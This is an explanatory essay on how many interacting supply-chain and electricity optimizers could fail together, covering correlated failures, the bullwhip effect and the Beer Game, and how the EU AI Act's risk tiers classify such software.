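# Systemic risk from AI that optimizes logistics and infrastructure out of public view

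## What logistics and infrastructure optimizers do, and what makes a risk systemic

Logistics and infrastructure optimizers are programs that decide how much stock to order, where to store it, how to route it, what to charge for transport and when to buy electricity. They range from simple statistical formulas in stock-control systems to newer AI agents, which are built on language models and make decisions and act on them with little human involvement. Retailers, carriers, warehouse operators, farms and power companies each run these programs for their own purposes, and the public rarely encounters them. When a single optimizer goes wrong, its owner usually bears most of the loss, such as spoiled stock or half-empty trucks. The larger concern is the harm that many optimizers could cause together through the supply chains, markets and power lines they share.

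### The decisions behind a carton of milk

In a large supermarket chain, software can make at least seven decisions about a carton of milk between the farm and the shelf, though few chains automate all seven.

| Decision | Main inputs | Objective | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Past sales, promotions, weather, season | Smallest forecast error | Planners, mostly when a number looks odd |
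| Replenishment order | Forecast, stock on hand and on order, lead time | Few empty shelves, little waste | Store manager, distribution centre |
| Truck route | Addresses, loads, delivery windows, traffic, drivers' hours | Fewest miles and hours | Dispatcher, driver |
| Warehouse slot | Expected orders, temperature limits, free space, available machines | Shortest handling time | Warehouse staff |
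| Freight price | Free trucks, demand on the route, fuel cost, rivals' prices | Carrier's profit | The company that ships the milk |
| Electricity purchase for the cold store | Hourly prices, weather, temperature limits | Lowest power bill | Energy manager; the grid operator sees only total load |
| Collection from the farm | Expected yield, storage life, the dairy's orders | Least spoilage and transport cost | Dairy, farmer |

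The replenishment order often comes from an order-up-to policy, a rule that restores stock to a target:

order = target − (stock on hand + stock on order)

If the target is 150 cartons and the store has 60, with another 40 on the way, the program orders 50. The target has to cover expected sales until the new order arrives, plus a margin for error, so it rises with the lead time (the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods).

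Better forecasts help less here than one might expect. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a 2026 vision statement by operations-management researchers and practitioners, points out that it hardly matters whether a model predicts sales of 63.5 units or 65.3 when the goods travel in cases of 24. It adds that most supply chain costs come from the labor and energy used to store and move goods, and that forecast errors account for much less.

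Each objective in the table covers only one company. The retailer's cost formula leaves out the trouble that a sudden large order causes the dairy, and the cold store's leaves out the peak it helps to create on the grid. Contracts and prices pass only some of those costs back to the firm that caused them. The shopper sees the price and whether there is milk, but none of the seven decisions.

### How far software makes these decisions in 2026

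Much of the automation is old. Order-up-to rules remain the "workhorses" of inventory control, according to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*. Machine learning has mostly improved the inputs to those rules, such as demand forecasts, which can now draw on hundreds of variables. The gain is uneven, and the paper cites a 2023 study by Bonilla and colleagues in which machine learning did not consistently beat classical statistical forecasts. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns an ordering policy through trial and error guided by rewards, needs large amounts of data and simulation. The paper predicts that it will take over stable, repetitive replenishment and leave the exceptions to people. Language models have so far served largely as an interface. Planners at Microsoft's cloud supply chain, for example, use one to question an optimization model in ordinary language, but the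 mathematical model still does the optimizing.

Some deployments are well documented. Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD.com run fleets of warehouse robots that change routes and tasks as order volumes shift. *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (Stroh, 2026) reported that the department store chain was moving an AI forecasting tool for replenishment from pilot to broader use. The grocer Albertsons gave its warehouse workers a program for judging whether pallets of strawberries meet its quality standards (Wells, 2026, *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*). The experts Wells consulted advised grocers to prepare for "agentic operations", which suggests that few grocers have them yet.

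Companies' accounts of themselves are weaker evidence. In *Walmart bets on AI and digital twins to shape its supply chain* (2026), by Gross, Walmart's Indira Uppuluri credits AI and digital twins (simulated copies of a physical network) with keeping goods moving through wars and bad weather. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (2026), also by Gross, collects similar statements from earnings calls, where executives have an incentive to make their companies sound advanced.

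Official surveys give a rough measure of how many firms use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.48 percent a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Among transport and storage firms, the share was 11.2 percent in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*. Spain's statistics office, INE, found that 11.64 percent of firms, apparently of those that use AI, use it for logistics, compared with 24.92 percent for business administration. These surveys count any use of AI, so they include a haulier with one chatbot but probably leave out a grocer whose stock formula has placed every order for twenty years. Low figures for AI therefore don't mean that people place the orders by hand.

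Vendors describe automation that is much further along. Retail Times' *Blue Yonder launches Agentic AI to tackle retail’s $1.2T (£880bn) stockout* (2026), a press release from the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder, offers AI agents as the answer to a 1.2-trillion-dollar problem of stockouts and returns. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) opens with an unnamed, hypothetical ship that detects a threat in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around Africa and renegotiates its deliveries with no human involved. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (2026), by Gieger and Metzger, is more careful. Metzger runs industry AI at the software company SAP, but the article concedes that most supply chains still depend on fragmented systems and on people to pass decisions along. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending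 on supply-chain software with agent features will grow from under 2 billion dollars in 2025 to 53 billion by 2030. Such spending is a poor measure of how many decisions firms hand over to the software, but the trend towards handing over more is clear enough.

Interacting agents were even rarer in 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found groups of advanced agents mainly in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses, with a few in finance and military planning. So for most of the milk chain in 2026, the optimizer is probably a formula or a learned forecast, with a person on call.

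That person matters most in a crisis. Automated forecasting, replenishment and routing work well in steady conditions and falter in disruptions. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* observes this of the COVID-19 pandemic, when conditions fell outside the historical data the models were trained on. A pandemic also reaches every company at about the same time, so their models are likely to go wrong together.

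### What makes a risk systemic

A risk is systemic when many parts of a system can fail together or in sequence, causing a far greater loss than the failure of any one part. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the collapse of an entire market or financial system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, applies it to any combination of people and technology whose failure could seriously damage social values, assets or goods. This definition covers slow erosion, such as political polarization through social media, as well as sudden collapse. Sudden collapse is the more pressing risk for food and electricity.

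What turns ordinary breakdowns into a systemic event is correlation. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than independent failures would. For two firms A and B:

P(A and B both fail) > P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Suppose each of ten supermarket chains has a 1 percent chance on any given day that its ordering system goes down. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten go down on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten rent the same system, and outages happen only when that system fails, the chance is 1 percent, so all ten would go down together about once every three months. In both cases each chain has an outage on about one day in a hundred, so an auditor could not tell from a single chain's outage record which case applied.

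Failures come to coincide by three main routes.

*Amplification through delay*, also called the bullwhip effect, builds from one firm to the next. Because goods take time to arrive, a program that reacts to a shortage before earlier orders come in can order too much, and its supplier then reacts to a bigger swing in demand. For example, if a holiday weekend lifts milk sales slightly, each firm in the supply chain orders a little extra to rebuild its stock, and the dairy's orders rise by more than shoppers' purchases did.

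*Synchronized reaction to one signal* happens when many programs receive the same information and respond the same way at the same time. For example, hundreds of cold stores receive the same forecast of cheap power at 2 a.m., start their compressors together and create a new peak in demand.

*Common cause* means that one fault, input or supplier disables several systems at once. For example, a faulty update to one vendor's ordering software leaves four supermarket chains unable to order on the same morning.

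These mechanisms need different remedies. In a synchronized reaction, every machine works as its maker intended, so there is nothing to repair. A common cause involves a fault or error, and a single repair often ends the trouble. Amplification can happen without a shared signal or supplier, because the flow of orders from firm to firm is enough to produce it.

Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical synchronized reaction in an electricity market. A favorable forecast of renewable supply crosses a threshold in several trading programs, and they buy. The price rises a little, so programs that follow trends buy as well. Trade news reports the rise, and programs that scan the news for market mood buy too. The price drifts away from the real cost of generation until an outage, a change in the weather or a round of profit-taking brings it down fast. Each step is plausible, since they cite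 existing trading software capable of it. They acknowledge that real trading programs may have rules for exiting the market, but argue that even a short burst of imitation could do harm.

The routes can reinforce one another. Hammond and colleagues, discussing the 2010 Flash Crash in US stocks, note that agents with similar strategies may all buy or sell at once in response to a common signal, and that the problem could grow if a handful of AI models underlie a vast number of seemingly different agents. Gieger and Metzger, writing from the vendor's side, raise the same possibility for logistics, where firms with similar data and optimization logic could all seek the same suppliers and trucks. In the CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, a 2023 research proposal, firms share either off-the-shelf software from one supplier or a single model that they all call. The proposal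 gives a reason to look for hidden links between firms' decisions, but it contains no measurements from supply chains.

### Why a system can be safe alone and unsafe among others

The sociologist Charles Perrow described the general form of this problem in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), a book first published in 1984 and centered on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that two properties of a system together make major accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other outside the planned sequence of work, so no operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow defined as "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as quoted in the essay *When accidents are normal*. Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it arises from these properties, even if it is rare or baffling.

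A system can fail badly even when all its parts are ordinary. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells Perrow's case involving a coffee maker and a fire on board an airliner. The fire reignited twice during the descent. The crew could not dump fuel and landed at night, 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Putting a coffee maker on a plane is simple, but testing it on a kitchen counter would have revealed very little.

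The supply chain for fresh milk is tightly coupled because cows give milk every day, a dairy can hold it only briefly, and the stock soon spoils if a cold store loses power. Tinned tomatoes can be stored for weeks, so Perrow's account fits some goods far better than others. It also provides no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. Critics who study "high-reliability organizations" point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have mostly avoided catastrophe. I would not rely on that comparison for logistics, because a carrier has a captain, while nobody is in command of the whole milk supply chain.

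The reason a solo test misses the danger is easy to write down. Let x₁ be the decision of the first firm's optimizer, x₂ that of the second, and so on up to xₙ. Let s stand for the conditions that each program takes as given, such as prices, lead times and free trucks. Optimizer i picks the xᵢ that minimizes its owner's cost Cᵢ(xᵢ, s). A test on past data holds s fixed. In use, s depends on what everyone does:

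s = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The cheapest choice for one firm can be a bad one when many firms make it, because together they change the conditions that made it cheap. One cold store that moves a megawatt of cooling to 2 a.m. barely affects the grid, but three hundred doing the same move 300 megawatts, as much as a power station produces.

Hammond and colleagues make the same point about AI, writing that a system can "function as intended *locally* while contributing to significant harms *globally*". One of their examples is Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. A program using it alone is mathematically guaranteed to reach the best policy under modest conditions. That guarantee does not cover several such learners with partly conflicting interests, which can cycle without ever settling. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make such problems harder to manage, because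 software agents are easy to copy, act fast and can connect to many others.

Darius and colleagues list "Lack of System-Level Safety" among their risks and draw on the computer scientist John Rushby for two ways in which safe components can form an unsafe system. The components may interact in a way nobody anticipated, as when a cold store's power contract affects milk deliveries. Or they may behave unexpectedly along a known connection, as when a routine order arrives at five times its usual size. Darius and colleagues also cite experiments by Erisken and colleagues in which adding up the results for individual language models did not predict how the models behaved as a group.

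The evidence for this argument is limited. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most work on unstable dynamics has used small, abstract games and simple learning programs, and in early 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. Better evidence would require testing many firms' optimizers together. This is hard to arrange because developers would have to coordinate, as Hammond and colleagues note, and because firms keep their software secret. For example, a supermarket would need its rivals' ordering software to test how its own behaves alongside theirs.

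## How AI risk tiers classify logistics and grid optimizers

A government, unlike a supermarket, could make rival chains hand over their ordering software for a joint test. How closely a government examines an AI system depends largely on the system's risk tier, a class defined in a law or company policy. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has some of the most elaborate tiers. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications, are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Providers of minimal-risk systems have almost no duties under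 the Act, and most of the software that helps get a carton of milk to a supermarket is in this tier.

### Why an ordering program falls outside the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes into the high-risk tier. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The use route covers the uses that Annex III lists in eight areas, including employment, policing and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat that list as exhaustive. An unlisted use stays out of the tier, however much damage it could do, until the Commission formally adds it.

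The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. If a large chain orders milk using a fixed order-up-to formula, that program probably doesn't qualify, but a learned demand forecast does. Optimizers can also qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes systems "based on search and optimisation" in a catalogue of AI technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems.

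The product route does not cover this program, which is not part of any regulated product. The robots in the chain's warehouse come closer to being covered, because software that stops a robot before it hits someone is a safety component, though software that picks the robot's quickest path is not. Even for the robots, few of the Act's own duties apply, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

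That leaves Annex III, whose second point covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It omits food, which is odd because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services that does cover large food producers and distributors. In the European Commission's draft, "road traffic" covers road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems but not hauliers, so it does not include milk trucks either.

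Other points of Annex III apply to the milk supply chain, but only to software that evaluates individual people. A program that assigns tasks to warehouse staff based on their individual behavior is high-risk, while the program that determines whether three hundred stores have milk is not. Under the draft, a system that scores creditworthiness is likewise high-risk only if it scores people, so a bank's program could cut off credit to an incorporated dairy without being classified as high-risk.

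The ordering program therefore falls into the minimal-risk tier. Its owner still has to support AI literacy among the staff who use it, a general duty that the Omnibus softened in 2026. The Act does not require the owner to find out how the program behaves when every other chain uses one too.

### The test for infrastructure software

Electricity, unlike food, is on the list, but the sector is only one of the conditions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls the result a "narrow gateway". All three conditions must hold:

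high-risk = listed sector AND designated critical entity AND safety component

The sector condition is broad. Under electricity, the Commission includes suppliers, generators, grid operators, market operators, energy storage and demand response, in which customers are paid to shift their consumption. A firm that manages the compressors of many cold stores could meet the condition.

The company using the system must be one that its national government has identified as critical under the 2022 directive. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same system falls outside the tier when a company without that status uses it. Before designating a company, governments consider how many users and other sectors depend on it. This gives some attention to wider consequences, but governments assess each company separately. If forty small firms each manage ten cold stores with the same rented software, probably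 none would be designated, although together they control as much load as a large firm.

The hardest condition to meet is that the system must be a safety component. In the European Commission's draft, infrastructure software qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, whether by monitoring for danger, flagging essential maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The draft excludes software that is merely "supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", including software that improves efficiency or reduces cost. This rules out most optimizers by definition.

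| System | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Prevents damage to the centre and harm to people |
| Traffic lights that adjust to live traffic | Yes | Limits physical harm to road users |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component in the water supply |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Monitors critical functions |
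| Traffic analysis that changes no signals | No | Offers insight but no direct protection |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Early warning of outages, sent to a control centre | No | One precaution among several |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm |

The Commission's reasons are not always consistent, because it treats being dispensable as evidence both for and against software being a safety component. A system that recognizes overweight loads on weak bridges is high-risk, partly because nobody needs it to manage the bridge, so it resembles an emergency button. Predictive maintenance for roads is not high-risk, partly because traffic systems can function without it.

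This awkwardness comes from the preamble to the 2024 Act, which describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. That description suits an alarm but fits badly with a program that decides which power plants run, because the grid cannot work without such a program. Yet the same part of the preamble gives the category's purpose as preventing failures that endanger life "at large scale" and disrupt social and economic activity. The program that runs the system is more likely to cause such a failure than the alarm attached to it.

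### The forecaster without a "direct link" to harm

The imbalance forecaster in the last row of the table predicts gaps between generation and consumption on a power grid a short time ahead, in the Commission's example for 15-minute intervals. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so the grid operator closes any gap, called an imbalance, by paying power plants, batteries or large customers to adjust. The operator plans with the forecast, and power companies and traders use it to adjust their own positions.

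The European Commission rates such a forecaster as not high-risk, for lack of "a direct link between the system and potential harm". It accepts that a malfunction could mislead firms inside and outside the operator into poor decisions about which plants to run and how to hedge. It also accepts that those decisions can affect grid stability and, as a result, disrupt the electricity supply.

To use invented numbers, a grid might be heading for a shortage of 200 megawatts when the forecaster predicts a surplus. Battery owners start charging and some generators cut their output, which raises the shortage to 600 megawatts. If the operator has enough reserves, the mistake only costs money. Otherwise, the grid's frequency falls and customers lose power.

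The Commission is right in a sense that the link is indirect, since other firms' decisions and the operator's reserves stand between the forecast and the blackout. But in this example, those firms turn a wrong forecast into 400 megawatts of real imbalance. Because they react in sync, the harm depends on how many of them respond. A test that looks for a direct link will almost always miss this mechanism.

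The draft is less strict about indirect harm on the roads. It includes a traffic control system that communicates with road users and gives some of them priority. The Commission counts gridlock and the obstruction of ambulances among the "direct and immediate" risks of the system's failure. Yet harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck in traffic seems at least as indirect as harm to a patient whose ventilator loses power.

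The draft rates the sewage predictor and a translation tool for control rooms and drivers as high-risk, although both only supply information. The forecaster's different rating therefore can't be explained by the fact that it only supplies information while the traffic system changes the lights itself. Human supervision of the forecaster doesn't explain its rating either, because the European Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so has no effect on whether Annex III covers it.

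A better defense is that grids have other safeguards. The draft tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which is sensible if the backup is independent. Suppose the forecaster makes a dangerous error on one day in a hundred, and the backup fails equally often. Independent failures would coincide about once in 27 years, but if all the failures came from bad weather data that both systems use, they would coincide about once every hundred days. The draft does not tell assessors to check for such a common cause.

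The amended law may also undermine the forecaster's rating. The Commission published its draft in May 2026, before the European Union adopted the final text of the Omnibus in July. Under the Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Omnibus added an exclusion, Article 6(1a), for systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimization, efficiency and automation. It also added Article 6(1b), under which a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

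On a plain reading, an optimizer can therefore be a safety component if its failure would be dangerous, even if nobody built it for safety. The Commission's list of six protective functions hardly allows for this reading. But the Commission accepts that the forecaster's errors can disrupt the electricity supply, and a long blackout is dangerous, so there is a fair case for placing the forecaster in the high-risk tier.

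The argument is far from certain to succeed. Article 6(1b) covers failures that "would" endanger people, which is a stricter test than "can". The preamble to the Omnibus also states that the old definition risked extending the tier too far, so a court might hesitate to read the new one broadly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the same package, acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

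Public consultation on the draft guidelines ended on 23 June 2026, and the Commission seems not to have adopted a final version by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers official developments up to 24 November, including a new consultation on a template for fundamental-rights assessments, but does not report the guidelines' adoption. This is thin evidence, because the newsletter is fortnightly and an earlier issue could have covered it. If the draft can still be changed, the forecaster is an obvious example to reconsider in light of Article 6(1b).

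### When the duties begin

For now the rating makes no practical difference, because the high-risk duties have not started. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so mainly because there were too few of the technical standards that companies need to prove that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

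For some infrastructure, the delay will last beyond the date the duties begin. A system already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells its first grid-protection system in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Infrastructure operators tend to keep equipment for a long time, so old designs may remain common well into the 2030s.

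Duties that concern contact with the public stayed on the original schedule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that chatbots would have to identify themselves as AI, and that AI-generated images, video and audio would need labels. In December 2026, the Act therefore requires a grocer's website to tell shoppers that they are chatting with a machine, but its high-risk rules do not yet apply to AI that helps decide when to shut down part of a grid. Other laws do apply to the grid.

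### How far the tiers follow closeness to consumers

Colorado comes closest to a consumer-centered scheme, because its SB 26-189 covers consequential decisions about consumers. In the state's first AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, "consequential" referred to matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and "consumer" meant any Colorado resident. Milk orders and grid forecasts are not decisions about a resident, so they fall outside the scheme even if their failure would affect every resident at once.

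The EU's disclosure duties also depend on contact with people, but its high-risk tier does not. The draft rates water-pressure sensors, fire-alarm controllers in data centres and the cameras around substations as high-risk, though few consumers see them. It leaves out some software that the public uses directly, such as a university chatbot that answers applicants' questions about admission. In all the high-risk systems, few steps separate the software from an identifiable harm, such as a burst pipe or a rejected job application. Software close to consumers often has fewer of these steps, which may be why people confuse closeness to consumers with high risk.

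South Korea classifies AI more by sector. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas. These areas include energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending. The definition lacks the Commission's requirement that a system directly protect physical integrity, so the imbalance forecaster is more likely to qualify, though that would depend largely on how strictly officials interpret "significantly". Grocery-ordering software is no more likely to qualify than in Europe, because the food supply is not a listed area.

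None of these laws was written mainly to address interacting optimizers. The same is true of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of frontier models.

### What a test of direct harm gets right

A direct link between a system and a harm shows the law whom to protect and whom to hold responsible. A person whom a hiring program rejects can complain, and an investigator can examine the program's data and rerun the decision. If 200 trading programs follow a bad forecast and cause a blackout, the investigator has to work out how much each one contributed. Perhaps no single program made a difference, because the other 199 would have caused the blackout anyway. That makes a duty not to cause harm hard to enforce. Duties imposed in advance, such as keeping records or sharing data, avoid this problem, so the argument supports using direct links to assign blame more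 than using them to decide which systems to scrutinize.

The cost of compliance is the more practical concern. The European Commission justifies its short list of high-risk uses by the need to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems. If every program that might contribute to a chain of failures were classified as high-risk, nearly all logistics software would be, including the route planner of a haulier with six trucks. The EU has already found compliance more burdensome than it expected, which is one reason it passed the Omnibus.

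It is also unclear how much protection the money would buy. The high-risk duties cover a system's data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. An ordering program could satisfy all of them and still send the dairy the same oversized order as every other chain's program.

Rating the imbalance forecaster high-risk would still do some good. Its provider would have to analyze foreseeable risks, which should include what happens when the market acts on a wrong forecast. The provider would also have to monitor the system in use and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Those reports could be more useful than another accuracy test, because the system's errors spread through other companies.

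Defenders of the tiers can also point to existing rules. EU rules on grid operation require the operators of continental Europe's shared grid to keep enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Three hundred cold stores that each move a megawatt of cooling to the same hour would use up a tenth of that. Finance has its own controls on trading software, so it is reasonable to ask what an AI rating would add in either sector.

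The defense is weaker for food. Hygiene law protects shoppers from unsafe food but barely addresses ordering programs that cause shortages. The 2022 directive requires designated food distributors to assess risks and prepare for disruptions, but not to compare their ordering software with their competitors'.

### What a rating for one system leaves out

Critics mainly object that the tiers rate systems one at a time. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the AI Act ties systemic risk too closely to the capabilities of frontier models, and draw attention to failures that arise from interactions among AI agents. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly that risk-based regulation assumes linear cause and effect and stable system boundaries, whereas harm often emerges through feedback and through people's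 adaptation to the rules.

The complaint is largely correct about the EU's high-risk tier, and the timing of the rating makes the problem worse. A provider classifies a system before selling it, based on the purpose the provider has defined, when nobody yet knows whether one company will use it or three hundred. The ordering software of ten supermarket chains gets the same rating whether each chain runs its own system or all ten rent one, although only the shared system is likely to fail at all ten chains on the same day.

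Under the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and jointly influence an individual decision. It treats AI agents that coordinate through linked actions the same way. This is meant to stop providers from escaping the high-risk tier by splitting a product into harmless-looking pieces. The rule applies only if the pieces together serve a high-risk purpose, so it doesn't cover ten chains whose ordering programs happen to react alike, since they have no common purpose.

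Another part of the Act considers how many businesses rely on a system, but only for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and many AI agents. The Commission can place such a model under stricter rules for systemic risk partly because of its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The resulting duties cover other risks, which Xinhua lists as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A specialized forecasting model shared by ten supermarket chains would not count as general-purpose.

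Critics find it harder to define a better threshold. "Could contribute to a systemic failure" describes too many programs to be useful as a legal test, and whether the number of dependents would work better is a separate question. But a low rating also has a drawback that people who argue from proportionality tend to overlook. Providers have to register high-risk systems with the authorities but not ordinary ordering and routing software, so the Act gives regulators no list from which they could learn that ten competing chains depend on the same program.

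## How small changes in demand grow along a supply chain

Firms that rent the same ordering program share a weak point, but a supply chain can also become unstable when every firm runs its own software and every program works correctly. The best-studied example is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more and more as they pass upstream, away from shoppers and toward farms and factories. Each level of the chain, such as retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory, is called a stage. Firms at one stage usually see only the orders they receive from the stage below.

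Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, illustrated the effect with case studies in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) and traced it to the structure and ordinary policies of firms. Executives at Procter & Gamble later named it the bullwhip effect. According to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*, the executives noticed that parents bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

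Because of these swings, a factory pays for overtime in some weeks and has idle machines in others, and it keeps extra stock because it can't tell which kind of week is coming. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) cites trade estimates from 1993 that put the excess cost at 12.5 to 25 percent.

### The Beer Game

MIT developed a board game, the Beer Distribution Game, that lets people experience the effect. Thousands have played it, from high school students to chief executives, and researchers have recently had AI agents play it too. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing how many cases of beer customers want, ships them from stock and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler deals with the distributor in the same way, and the distributor with the factory, which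 brews the beer. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer knows what customers are buying.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987), a working paper published as a journal article in 1989, analyzed eleven of these games, with 44 players. Customer demand changed only once, in week 5, when it rose from four cases a week to eight. The factories' orders climbed to an average peak of 32 cases a week, then collapsed as surplus beer arrived. The variance of the factories' orders, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Teams spent about ten times as much as a simulated team that followed a simple rule with well-chosen settings. These figures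 may be slightly low, because Sterman discarded games with bookkeeping errors, which tended to be more common in the most unstable games.

To find out what the players were doing wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each one's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock on hand − b × stock on order)

Here *a* is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of the goods already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of *b* in Sterman's simulations was 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of what they had on order. Sterman compares them to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come.

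The factory player on a team called Grizzly ignored beer already on order and each week ordered about two thirds of the shortfall in stock. Because brewing took three weeks, the player ordered about twice the shortfall before any of that beer arrived. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and stock later peaked at 69 cases, while the distributor's orders fell to about five a week. On another team, Suds, the factory player counted everything on order and made up only 35 percent of the shortfall each week. That factory's orders swung less than its distributor's, so a single careful player can dampen the effect.

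Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman's facilitators asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell. Some refused to believe the real figures.

Ordinary replenishment software doesn't make the players' main mistake of undercounting stock on order, because an order-up-to policy subtracts that stock in full. Sterman also doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. Sterman suggested that the problem in the real economy is that each firm knows its own outstanding orders and investments but not its competitors'. If a milk shortage leads ten dairies to build new plants, each counts only its own, so a program that keeps perfect records for one dairy could still contribute to a glut.

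### Why careful buyers amplify demand too

Lee and colleagues asked whether the effect would persist if every buyer were fully rational. They began with an idealized retailer who doesn't need to forecast from past sales, pays no fixed cost per order and always pays the same price, and whose supplier can always deliver after a fixed lead time. This retailer does best by ordering up to a constant target, so each order equals the previous period's sales and demand passes upstream unchanged. They then dropped the four conditions one at a time and found that each change made orders more variable than sales, even though the retailer was still minimizing its own costs.

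When a busy week often precedes another busy week, a retailer has to forecast demand. After a surge in sales, it expects high sales to continue, so it replaces what it sold and also raises its stock target. Suppose half of any surge carries over to the next period. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, even if the retailer orders optimally, the variance of its orders is 1.75 times that of demand with no lead time, and 2.31 times with a lead time of one period. The variance of orders grows with lead time because the target has to cover more periods of the higher forecast.

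Order batching comes from the fixed cost of each order. A store that pays the same for a full truck as for a half-empty one will order once a week and fill it. Suppose ten stores each sell about 100 cartons a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and order every five working days. If two stores order each day, the orders the dairy receives vary no more than sales do. If each store picks its day at random, the variance of the dairy's daily orders is about 400 times that of sales. If all ten order on Monday, it is about 4,000 times, since the dairy gets orders for roughly 5,000 cartons that day and none for the next four. A dairy can plan for a regular Monday rush, so these ratios overstate the problem, but Lee and colleagues report that such bunching was common. Some manufacturers received more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week.

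Price changes have a similar effect. A buyer who knows that a supplier's discounts are temporary should stock up when the price is low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the retailer fills its store to 100 units during a discount and then orders nothing until stock falls below 30. Shoppers buy at their usual rate throughout, but the factory receives a large order and then none for a while.

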